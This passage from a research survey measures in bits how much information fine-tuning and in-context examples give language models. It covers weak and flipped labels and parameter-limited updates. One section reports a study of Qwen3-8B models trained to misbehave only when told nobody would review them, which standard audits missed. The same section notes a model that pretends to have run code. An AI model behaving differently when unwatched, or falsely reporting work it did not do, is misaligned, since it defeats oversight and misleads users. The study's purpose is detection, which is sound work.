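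*Bits That Count* reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its maximum score. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* had earlier limited the information differently, by restricting how many parameters could change.

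A model may learn a task quickly because the task is easy, so the most useful experiment changes what the model knows and keeps the task the same. The researchers first taught a model a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication written with the usual operator. This reduced the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the curve changed from the rising shape seen in teaching to the falling shape seen in elicitation.

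The experiment is good evidence that EDL depends on prior knowledge. It is weaker evidence that a low EDL means the model has a hidden ability, because an easy rule also gives a low EDL. We also can't tell which parts of the earlier training mattered, since learning multiplication gives a model practice with digits and with the form of the answers too.

### Scoring weak labels in bits

All these results assume that the training labels are the ones we want the model to predict. With weak labels, a researcher has to decide whether to calculate the final test loss on weak or gold labels.

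If the test labels come from the same supervisor as the training labels, the theory applies unchanged, but EDL measures how much the student has learned about its supervisor, including any systematic errors. A student can gain bits without changing any of its answers. Suppose it is always right and 99% confident, while the supervisor is wrong at random 20% of the time. The student's average loss on the weak labels is 1.34 bits. If training lowers its confidence to 80%, the loss falls to 0.72 bits because the student has learned the supervisor's error rate, although it has learned nothing about the task.

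Using gold test labels with weak training labels breaks the proof that EDL is non-negative, because the proof relies on a new training label taking the same expected number of bits to encode as a test label. The result can also be positive when the student has learned nothing. Suppose a student is always right, is 90% sure of each answer, and never changes. Encoding the same supervisor's labels with this student takes 0.79 bits each, while gold labels take 0.15. With 100 labels, the formula gives 79 − 15, or about 63 bits (79 and 15 are rounded), all of it from the supervisor's mistakes.

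A third option is to train on weak labels but use gold labels for both parts of the calculation. At each step, the researcher records how well the student predicts the gold label, then trains it on the weak one. A student that never changes now correctly scores zero. But the score is no longer the length of any message between Alice and Bob, because the model is trained on different labels from the ones used to calculate the score. The score is sure to be non-negative only if training on weak labels never makes the student worse at predicting gold ones, and whether that is true is usually what the researcher wants to find out. This option also requires a gold label for every training example.

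The three calculations below are for invented students, each trained on 100 labels with a 20% error rate. The losses change linearly during training.

| Student | Weak labels throughout | Weak training, gold test | Gold labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right and 90% sure, never changes | 0 bits | 63 | 0 |
| Starts the same, then adopts the supervisor's systematic errors | 32 | −32 | −32 |
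| Starts by guessing, learns the truth from labels with random errors, ends 80% sure | 14 | 54 | 34 |

When both students train on weak labels, the one whose accuracy falls from 100% to 80% has more than twice the EDL of the one whose accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. A student can learn to predict the systematic errors perfectly, but not the random ones. A large EDL on weak labels therefore doesn't show that the labels were good.

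Weak labels can also make elicitation look like teaching. Suppose the labels in the naming problem are wrong at random 40% of the time. The student has only 1 bit to learn, so this is about as pure a case of selection as possible. Yet for an ideal Bayesian student, EDL per label rises from 0.0012 bits after one label to about 0.0078 after roughly 50, before it starts to fall. Each label is so weak that the student needs dozens to become confident of the answer, and its loss falls gradually in the meantime. A researcher who saw only the first 50 labels would mistake this for teaching. At a 20% error rate, the rise is barely visible.

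*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of how models learn from people's corrections, notes that prequential coding compares how well models forecast a fixed series of responses, not how much useful supervision the person giving those responses provides.

Nobody appears to have measured EDL on weak labels yet. Shuffling the labels in the EDL experiments removes all their information about individual inputs, so those experiments don't show what happens when labels are partly right, or wrong in a consistent way.

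The closest experiment uses a different measure, compressed file size. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a model that otherwise stays fixed, and then compress it to the smallest file that keeps 90% of the improvement from training. That size depends on the model as well as the data. For the same maths data, it was 0.41 bits per adapter value for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a model specialised in the subject does not necessarily need fewer bits.

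They also trained adapters on maths problems that had the right final answers but explanations taken from other problems. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on the GSM8K maths problems from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the same adapter heavily then raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before the training. A version that kept only the adapter's strongest direction scored 81.4% when stored at 1 bit per value and 39.6% at 16 bits.

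Much of the recovery came from compression shrinking the update, and just scaling down the strongest direction gave most of the same benefit. David and colleagues conclude that training had made both useful and harmful changes to the adapter, and that compression removed more of the harmful ones. The supervision was an unusual mixture, since every final answer was correct, and they leave open whether naturally occurring errors in training data would behave the same way.

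## How small a change to the model is enough?

One way to measure fine-tuning in bits is to add up the codelengths of the labels, and another is to limit how many parameters training can change and count the bits needed to store them. Suppose training adjusts only 100 parameters, each stored at 16 bits, and the model then does the task well. Alice can send Bob the 100 new values instead of the labels, which takes 1,600 bits. The task therefore needed at most 1,600 bits beyond the pretrained model and whatever Alice and Bob agreed in advance. In general, changing k parameters stored at b bits each gives an upper bound of k × b bits.

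Alice and Bob have to agree on which parameters change. Naming 100 out of a billion takes about 2,465 bits, more than the values themselves take. Researchers avoid sending those bits by picking the parameters at random before training, so that Bob can repeat the choice from a shared random seed. If they try 1,000 seeds and keep the best, Alice needs another 10 bits to tell Bob which one they kept.

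The ceiling can be far too high. In the naming problem, changing the sign of one parameter might swap the names of the two groups. That parameter takes up 16 bits, but only the sign bit matters. With 100 parameters, many settings may work equally well. If one random setting in 1,000 works, Alice and Bob could generate the same random list of settings, and Alice could send the position of the first one that works. This takes about 11 bits on average, instead of 1,600 bits for all 100 parameters.

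### Random parameters and random directions

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) measures how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one closes when only a few randomly chosen parameters are trained. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. At 16 bits per parameter, 10 to 100 parameters can hold at most 160 to 1,600 bits, and 10,000 can hold at most 160,000 bits (20 kilobytes). The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task, including for reasoning models.

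The share of the gap closed follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then faster, then levels off. Suppose it is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters, with 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. It would then be at about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. On such a curve, there is no single number of parameters at which the ability appears. Some of the early rise could come from learning the answer format, as with EDL.

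Training a random subset of the parameters seems to be enough for reinforcement learning too. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reached this conclusion after training several random subsets for each model and task, including 20 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Different subsets needed different learning rates, but this doesn't raise the ceiling, because Bob receives the final values and doesn't have to repeat the training.

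An older version of the idea lets every parameter change, but only along a few random directions. The new parameters are

pretrained parameters + P × (d trained numbers)

where P is a fixed random matrix. The smallest d that gives a satisfactory result is the task's intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated that RoBERTa-large needed 207 numbers to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases (the MRPC dataset) and 774 to judge whether two questions mean the same (QQP). Random directions are unlikely to be the best ones, so they expected the true dimensions to be much lower.

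"Satisfactory" meant reaching 90% of the score from full fine-tuning, which is easier than closing 90% of the gap between a simple baseline and full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning scores 88% and always giving the more common answer scores 68%, the target is 79.2%, which closes only 56% of the gap.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The dimension fell steadily during pretraining, even though the model wasn't being trained on those tasks. The target was 90% of the performance each snapshot could reach with full fine-tuning, so later snapshots generally met a higher target by adjusting fewer numbers. This is good evidence that pretraining makes the change a task requires smaller.

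Successful training in a small number of dimensions doesn't by itself show that pretraining was the reason. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) trained a small image model with 1.8 million parameters from scratch, along random directions only. The transition from failed to successful training was centred at roughly 380 to 3,300 directions, depending on the set-up. The paper gives these figures as a rough location for the transition, not as a comparison of accuracy with full training. Still, the same network with random starting parameters is a necessary control, as it is for label-efficiency curves.

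### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure prompts, training examples and parameter changes on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, given a pretrained model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. No procedure can compute this length in general, so they search for short programs and use the length of the shortest one they find as an upper bound.

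They built three kinds of program. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and the third contains the trained values of an adapter. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training examples at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% of the school maths problems in GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes. Without a program, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never got above 1.1% with any program tried, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version, so these high scores clearly depended on pretraining.

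The last few points of accuracy can require much longer programs. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, making the program longer than 10,000 bits hardly mattered. That training included GSM8K's training problems, so some of the information may have moved from the program into the model. The number of bits needed therefore depends on which version of the model is the starting point.

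### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number of trained parameters down to one. Even the smallest standard adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each of the model's weight matrices W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, usually the top two in the experiments, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which all the weight matrices can share.

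Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K when reinforcement learning trained 13 such numbers, or 208 bits, and 95% when it trained 120. Fine-tuning on written solutions gave only 83% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that written solutions contain many details of wording, and training pushes the model to fit them all. A yes-or-no reward carries at most 1 bit, which concerns only whether the answer is right. The size of the update needed therefore depends on the form of supervision as well as on the task.

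The gain on GSM8K from training the 13 numbers is unclear, because the paper gives the model's score before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain is either 15 points or about three. The average score across six maths benchmarks is more informative. Training on harder problems raised it from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, to 53.2% with 196 and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

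The proposed explanation, which is close to concept selection, is that the model may already know how to solve the problems and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Coin-flip rewards also improved a Qwen maths model by 21 points, so training the same 13 parameters with random rewards would help show how much of the gain depends on correct answers.

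### Few bits, many labels

If 208 bits are enough to change the model, the trained model can retain at most 208 bits from the labels, so in one sense the labels carried little information. But finding those 208 bits may still have required many labels.

Suppose there are only two possible updates, so specifying the right one takes 1 bit, and they give different answers on one input in 1,000. A random gold label has a 0.1% chance of distinguishing them, so it takes about 3,000 labels to have a 95% chance of seeing one that does. Weak labels can increase the number needed. In the naming problem, where every input is informative, a majority vote needs about 65 labels to reach 95% accuracy if the labels are wrong at random 40% of the time. If the supervisor is systematically wrong on exactly the inputs where the two updates differ, more of its labels only favour the wrong update.

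The published experiments used far more labels than the size of the update would suggest:

| Model and task | Numbers trained | Ceiling at 16 bits each | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MRPC | 207 | 3,312 bits | about 3,700 |
| RoBERTa-large, QQP | 774 | 12,384 bits | about 363,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 13 | 208 bits | 7,500 answers, giving 90,000 rewards |

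The 90,000 rewards come from three rounds of four attempts at each of 7,500 problems. The final update retains at most 0.0023 bits per reward. Some of the rewards were probably unnecessary, and Morris and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning succeeded with a single training problem. To find out how many were needed, a researcher would have to train the same 13 numbers on problem sets of different sizes.

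Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this difference between finding an update and storing it. They first train a teacher model with a large adapter, then train a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions. On average, the student's update was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. On maths, this method gave about 10% higher training rewards than training the tiny update directly for the same number of steps, because direct training was worse at finding a good short update, even though one existed.

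They wanted short updates because these come with a guarantee. If an update takes C bits to store, the model's accuracy on new problems is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√((0.69C + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

below its accuracy on m training problems, provided that it attempts each problem many times. The reasoning resembles the Occam bound, because there are at most 2^C updates of C bits and ln(2^C) is 0.69C. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of failure, the allowance is about 10 percentage points. For 1,600 bits it is 27 points, and for a megabyte the guarantee is worthless. Halving the allowance takes four times as many problems.

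Zhu, Alur and Kang separate the capacity used during the search from the capacity counted for the final model. Only the final model's capacity appears in C, so the formula doesn't depend on how the update was found. The guarantee applies to whatever reward the training problems use. If a weak supervisor decides which answers are correct, a short update guarantees agreement with that supervisor on new problems, including those where the supervisor is systematically wrong.

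### Large updates that hold little

A large update can also contain very little information. In Donoway and colleagues' example, Bob rebuilds the fine-tuned model from the labels, so the update can't contain more information than the number of bits needed to send the labels, no matter how many parameters change.

Earlier researchers had compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that even this figure is far too high. For SmolLM3 it comes to 3 billion bits, a hundred times the roughly 30 million bits needed to send the whole GSM8K training set.

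The parameters and the labels therefore each set a ceiling on the information learned, and the lower one applies. On MRPC, 3,700 yes-or-no labels can supply at most 3,700 bits. The 207 parameters take 3,312 bits at 16 bits each, which is slightly lower, or 6,624 bits at 32 bits each, which is higher. We therefore learn almost nothing about the MRPC labels from the small number of parameters that we couldn't learn by counting the labels. On QQP, the ceiling from the parameters is about 29 times lower than the one from the labels. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to estimate how much predictive information a given number of parameters can absorb, and so to predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning.

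Limiting the size of an update can stop a model from memorising random label errors, but it may not stop the model from learning systematic ones. Suppose that 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong at random 20% of the time. Recording which ones are wrong takes about 7,200 bits, so a 1,600-bit update cannot memorise all the errors. But a systematic error, such as marking every long solution wrong, might take only a few bits to learn. *Discrepancies are Virtue* likewise links low intrinsic dimension to weak-to-strong generalization through reduced variance, meaning that the student's predictions depend less on which labels it received. Reducing variance doesn't remove a mistake that runs through all the labels.

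### The same limit for different behaviours

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare behaviours under the same parameter limit instead of looking for the smallest possible change. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their replies. One version, for example, ignored flaws in a user's reasoning, and another left out obvious risks. None of ten standard attempts to expose the behaviours distinguished these models from well-behaved controls.

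The team then fine-tuned each model on 450 examples that openly showed the bad behaviour, allowing only 5% of the parameters to change. The models with the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than the controls did. Neither group learned anything when too few parameters could change, and the difference largely disappeared when all the parameters could change.

The same pattern appeared in a behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but a large search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of an adapter's parameters, training on pretended code runs reached 64% of the whole adapter's score, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

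The ceiling in bits is too high to be useful here, because even 5% of the smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model is about 150,000 parameters, or 2.4 million bits. The useful result is that one behaviour needs fewer parameters than another in the same model, with similar training.

That difference doesn't have to reflect what a model can do. Gemma 3 27B learned to express distress with 5% of the adapter's parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, even though it could presumably write Greek already. The number of parameters needed seems to depend on how strongly a model leans towards a behaviour, which is closer to salience than to ability. Kane and colleagues have not yet measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

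## What happens when labels contradict the prior?

Weak labels usually agree with a pretrained model's prior on most inputs, so when accuracy rises it is hard to tell whether the labels or the prior was responsible. Reversing the labels helps separate the two. Suppose a prompt contains 32 film reviews, with every favourable review labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one labelled "positive". If the model uses the examples only to recognise that the task is to judge sentiment, it will still call new favourable reviews positive, but if it treats the labels as evidence, it will start calling them negative.

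Researchers usually score the answers against the original labels. On a two-answer task, a model that ignores the flipped labels keeps its accuracy, and one that follows them falls well below 50%. A score near 50% means the labels have cancelled the prior without reversing it.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They used six datasets and compared models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. With every label flipped, the GPT-3 models still scored no lower than chance, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have given 9.7%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test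 on other model families and also found that flipped labels influence larger models more.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made models less able to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% accuracy, measured against the correct labels, when given flipped ones, but their instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored this ability, although none of the training labels were flipped.

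Wei and colleagues also replaced the answer words with "foo" and "bar". These labels keep the model from using the meanings of the original words, but they don't contradict its prior. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion.

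### Recognising a task or learning one

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the two abilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, a model uses the inputs and the list of possible labels, but not how they are paired. In task learning, it picks up the mapping from the input-label pairs. To separate the two abilities, the researchers compared three kinds of prompt on 16 datasets. The first used gold labels, and the second used random labels, which allow only task recognition. The third replaced the answer words with numbers or letters and left out the task description. They reassigned these symbols at random for every test question, so a model could learn their meanings only from the examples in the prompt.

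With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples helped much. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both model size and the number of examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with abstract labels as with gold ones. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities that random and abstract labels test compete during pretraining, and that models learn less well from examples when this competition is stronger.

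Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, recorded a model's prediction after every example until the prompt was full. They looked at the probabilities as well as the answers, because a model can become much less certain without changing its answer. They found that models learned to predict flipped labels better than chance, and so they dispute the claim that small models ignore such labels. However, the models' confidence levelled off well below the level it reached with ordinary labels. When "A" and "B" replaced the ordinary labels, models learned them more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than flipped ones, as we would expect if the prior favours neither letter. Warning the model that the labels were flipped helped at first, but not once the prompt contained many examples.

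Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context examples cannot fully overcome what a model learned in pretraining. But they also found that models give more weight to examples near the end of the prompt. If early examples have little effect, a model cannot gather much evidence from a long prompt, so the plateau may partly reflect a weakness of prompting.

### Newer models

The more recent replications mostly use small open models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using up to eight flipped examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.4% on film reviews with no examples and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so the labels cancelled the prior without reversing it. The "override rate" of exactly zero that the paper emphasises is uninformative, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no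 answer can match both.

On QQP, the dataset of question pairs, eight examples with flipped labels raised the same model's accuracy on the original labels from 40.6% to 71.6%. The examples apparently helped the model recognise the task, even though every label in the prompt was wrong.

With more examples, Llama 3.1 8B does adopt flipped labels. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave it up to 128 sentences of financial news, with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rotated. They describe the model's odds on the new mapping as

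log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the prior log odds, and γ and α are fitted constants. With independent examples, exact Bayesian updating would have α = 0. A larger α means that each further example counts for less. At α = 0.5, for instance, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. The formula, with an extra term for direct changes to the model's activations, predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96. Flipping the labels took substantially more examples than getting the model to adopt an unusual persona.

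*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that language models built on other architectures can also learn flipped labels on some tasks.

Accuracy can drop even when a model hasn't learned the mapping in the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples all labelled "cat", then a description of a dog. None answered "dog" more than 12% of the time. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and the nonsense words a combined probability of 42–67%. In the all-"cat" test, the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B favoured the right answer almost every time, but later layers replaced it.

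Liu's claim that the nonsense-word result is inconsistent with Bayesian accounts seems too strong. All eight examples contradict the idea that the answer is an animal's name, so a Bayesian learner could also reasonably expect another nonsense word.

These models are much smaller than current frontier models. The 2023 results suggest that larger models would more readily follow labels that contradict their priors, but instruction tuning may have the opposite effect.

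### Two modes from one rule

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, show how a single Bayesian learner can both recognise known tasks and learn new ones. In their model, pretraining data comes from several groups of tasks. Each task is a linear rule with some noise, and rules in the same group are similar. Examples in a prompt change how probable the learner considers each group, which lets it retrieve a known task. They also shift its estimate of the rule within each group, which lets it learn a new one.

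A toy case shows why a few biased examples can help while many of them hurt. Suppose rules of the form y = wx fall into two equally common groups, with slopes near 1 in one and near −1 in the other. Slopes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, label noise has a standard deviation of 1, and every input is 1 or −1. The user wants a slope of exactly 1, but all the examples follow a slope of 0.6.

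| Examples | Probability of the group near 1 | That group's estimated slope | Slope used for predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The last column averages the slopes of the two groups, weighted by their probabilities. After five examples, the learner is almost sure of the right group and has barely changed its estimate of that group's slope, so it predicts better than the examples alone would suggest. The group's estimated slope after k examples is (100 + 0.6k)/(100 + k). The 100 is the noise variance divided by the variance of slopes within the group, so the prior within the group counts for as much as 100 examples. If slopes within a group never varied, the learner would retrieve the right slope and keep it,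 however many biased examples followed.

Lin and Lee found the same pattern in GPT-4, with examples that followed a biased version of addition:

| Examples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching ordinary addition | 25.0% | 63.8% | 66.1% | 50.7% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Answers matching biased addition | 0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 39.5% | 75.6% | 83.2% |

GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum more than twice as often with two biased examples as with none. With eight, it mostly followed the biased rule. The number of examples tested would therefore affect whether a researcher concluded that GPT-4 only recognises tasks (if they stopped at two) or learns them (if they tried only 16).

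Random labels reduced accuracy only slightly in the 16-example prompts that Min and colleagues used, but Lin and Lee found that errors increase again when the prompt contains many more of them.

Retrieval can also go wrong when the labels are correct. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, then the same English question about bananas. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. In their theory, more examples eventually correct such a mistake as the model shifts from retrieval to learning from the examples.

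### Fine-tuning against the prior

Whether labels can override a prior depends on whether the model is prompted with them or fine-tuned on them. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the two methods using Gemma-2 27B and a task with at most 150 training examples. The model had to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting worked very poorly, and fine-tuning did much better. With fewer than 10 examples, the fine-tuned model was close to guessing, while the prompted model solved the puzzle but gave the unflipped answer. Adding an instruction that all answers were flipped substantially improved the fine-tuned models, in contrast to Kossen and colleagues' result for prompting.

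The difference was even larger on a task with nothing flipped, in which the model labels each digit of a 20-digit string according to a running count of ones. Prompting barely reached 2% accuracy with 300 examples. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples needed only about 30. The comparison isn't quite equal, because fine-tuning could go over each example up to 15 times and, unlike prompting, change the model's parameters.

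No one has yet established how many flipped labels fine-tuning generally needs, or measured well how that number changes with model size. The evidence is better for labels that contradict the prior only some of the time.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model on 2,818 examples of tasks such as routing support tickets. They replaced some labels with random wrong answers, or with the wrong answer that a well-trained model was most likely to confuse with the right one:

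| Training labels | Accuracy, approximately |
|---|---|
| None | 69.4% |
| All correct | 86.9% |
| 10% wrong at random | 86.7% |
| 20% wrong at random | 83.5% |
| 40% wrong at random | 78.2% |
| 20% replaced by the likeliest confusion | 79.5% |

Systematic errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. With systematic errors, the model's accuracy was close to the 79.8% it reached with 564 correct labels, so one correct label was worth about five from that set. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run, and language models generated all the data, including the "correct" labels.

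How closely a model follows wrong labels also depends on how long it trains. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that when BERT, an early language model, is fine-tuned on partly wrong labels, it first learns the general pattern, then largely ignores the wrong labels for a long period, and finally memorises them. The paper attributes this resistance to wrong labels mostly to pretraining. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites evidence that adapters generally cope with label errors better than full fine-tuning does, because they have less capacity to memorise.

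This resistance is weaker when errors follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but when the errors came from a weak model, they often improved at first and then learned the errors. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) similarly found that BERT withstands artificially injected errors but is vulnerable to errors from weak supervision. In *NoiseBench* (2024), which covers finding names in text, models memorised real labelling errors immediately and simulated ones only later.

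### What the model still knows afterwards

A model can give the answers it was trained on without fully losing the old ones. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. When the model answered new questions in its own words, its answers were about as wrong as its training data, but in multiple-choice questions it still gave the true answer a higher probability. A linear probe for truthfulness, though, separated true answers from false ones less clearly when the training answers were more severely wrong.

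How far training replaced the true fact also depended on how the data presented the false one. For each of 12 recent events, the researchers built two datasets with the same false outcome. They generated one from instructions to assert the outcome and never admit it was false, and the other from a description of a world in which it had happened. After training on the world-description data, the probe rated the false outcome at least as true as the real one for most events. After training on the instruction data, it more often rated the real outcome as truer.

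Training against the prior also had side effects. After training on wrong maths answers, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

### The opposite of the truth

Flipped labels test a model's response to evidence less strictly than they appear to, because the model could already have the concept "the opposite of the truth". If the model assumes that 20% of labels are wrong at random, each flipped label multiplies the odds in favour of this concept by 4, so five are enough to cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. A model that follows the flipped labels on 32 reviews may therefore only be selecting a concept it already had but considered unlikely. It must also already be able to judge sentiment, since 32 labels could hardly teach it to recognise favourable reviews.

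*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) gives some support to this reading. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on right answers to science questions and another on randomly chosen wrong ones, then compared the probabilities the two copies gave each candidate answer. Doubling the number of wrong answers could add more than 10 points of accuracy, while doubling the number of right ones added less than one point. On a question with four options, a right answer gives up to 2 bits of information, but a random wrong answer gives at most 0.42 bits because it rules out only one option. The researchers suggest that the wrong answers helped the model use knowledge it already had.

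Meaningless labels have the same weakness. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" creates the naming problem, in which the labels have to supply only 1 bit, enough to show which word stands for which class. Six symbols can be assigned to six types of question in 720 ways, so the labels there still have to supply only about 9.5 bits. Pan and colleagues concede that learning abstract labels could be an advanced form of task recognition.

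A stricter test uses an arbitrary concept. For example, a researcher could sort inputs into 16 kinds and, after pretraining has finished, flip a coin for each kind to decide whether its label is "yes" or "no". The flips pick one of 65,536 possible rules, so the prior can favour the right one only by luck. Learning the rule takes 16 bits and therefore at least 16 yes-or-no labels. The preference for poems that mention the sun is a milder case, because it is arbitrary but easy to describe.

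Two of the prompting studies came close to such a test. Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could learn to classify lists of numbers by a linear rule when the labels were meaningless words. Kossen and colleagues gave models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who wrote each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. The models could have used familiar concepts such as formality or message length, but they could learn which author wrote in which way only from the labels.

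## How can an experiment tell selection from evidence?

When a concept is arbitrary, the model has no existing concept to select, so it has to use the labels as evidence. Most concepts people care about are not arbitrary, and for those a single accuracy score is usually consistent with both selection and evidence. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary something that would affect the results more under one account than the other.

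These are the predictions if labels did only one of the two jobs:

| What varies | Labels only select a concept | Labels only supply evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | Accuracy levels off after a handful | Accuracy rises for as long as the labels cover new facts |
| Independent errors | The student needs a few more labels | The student needs several labels for every fact |
| Systematic errors | No harm, unless they make another familiar concept fit better | The student learns each error as a fact |
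| Copied mistakes | None, or all the mistakes of a wrong concept, even on new kinds of input | Only on the kinds of input that the labels covered |
| Salient or arbitrary concept | A salient concept takes few labels, and an arbitrary one is never learned | Both take about the same number |
| Changes to the prior | Making the concept more familiar greatly reduces the labels needed | Little effect |

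A real student's results will probably fall between the columns, and they may move from the left column to the right as the number of labels grows. The table omits flipped labels because a model can follow them by selecting "the opposite of the truth".

### Which mistakes students copy

Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the student and supervisor give the same answer. On a yes-or-no task, it has a simple relation to the student's accuracy. Where the supervisor is right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. Where the supervisor is wrong, the student either copies the error or gets the question right. So

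agreement − student's accuracy = e × (2c − 1)

where e is the supervisor's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the student copies.

With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student copies some errors. The confidence objective reduced agreement, mainly because students copied fewer errors. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy, so by the formula those students copied fewer than half of the supervisor's errors. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

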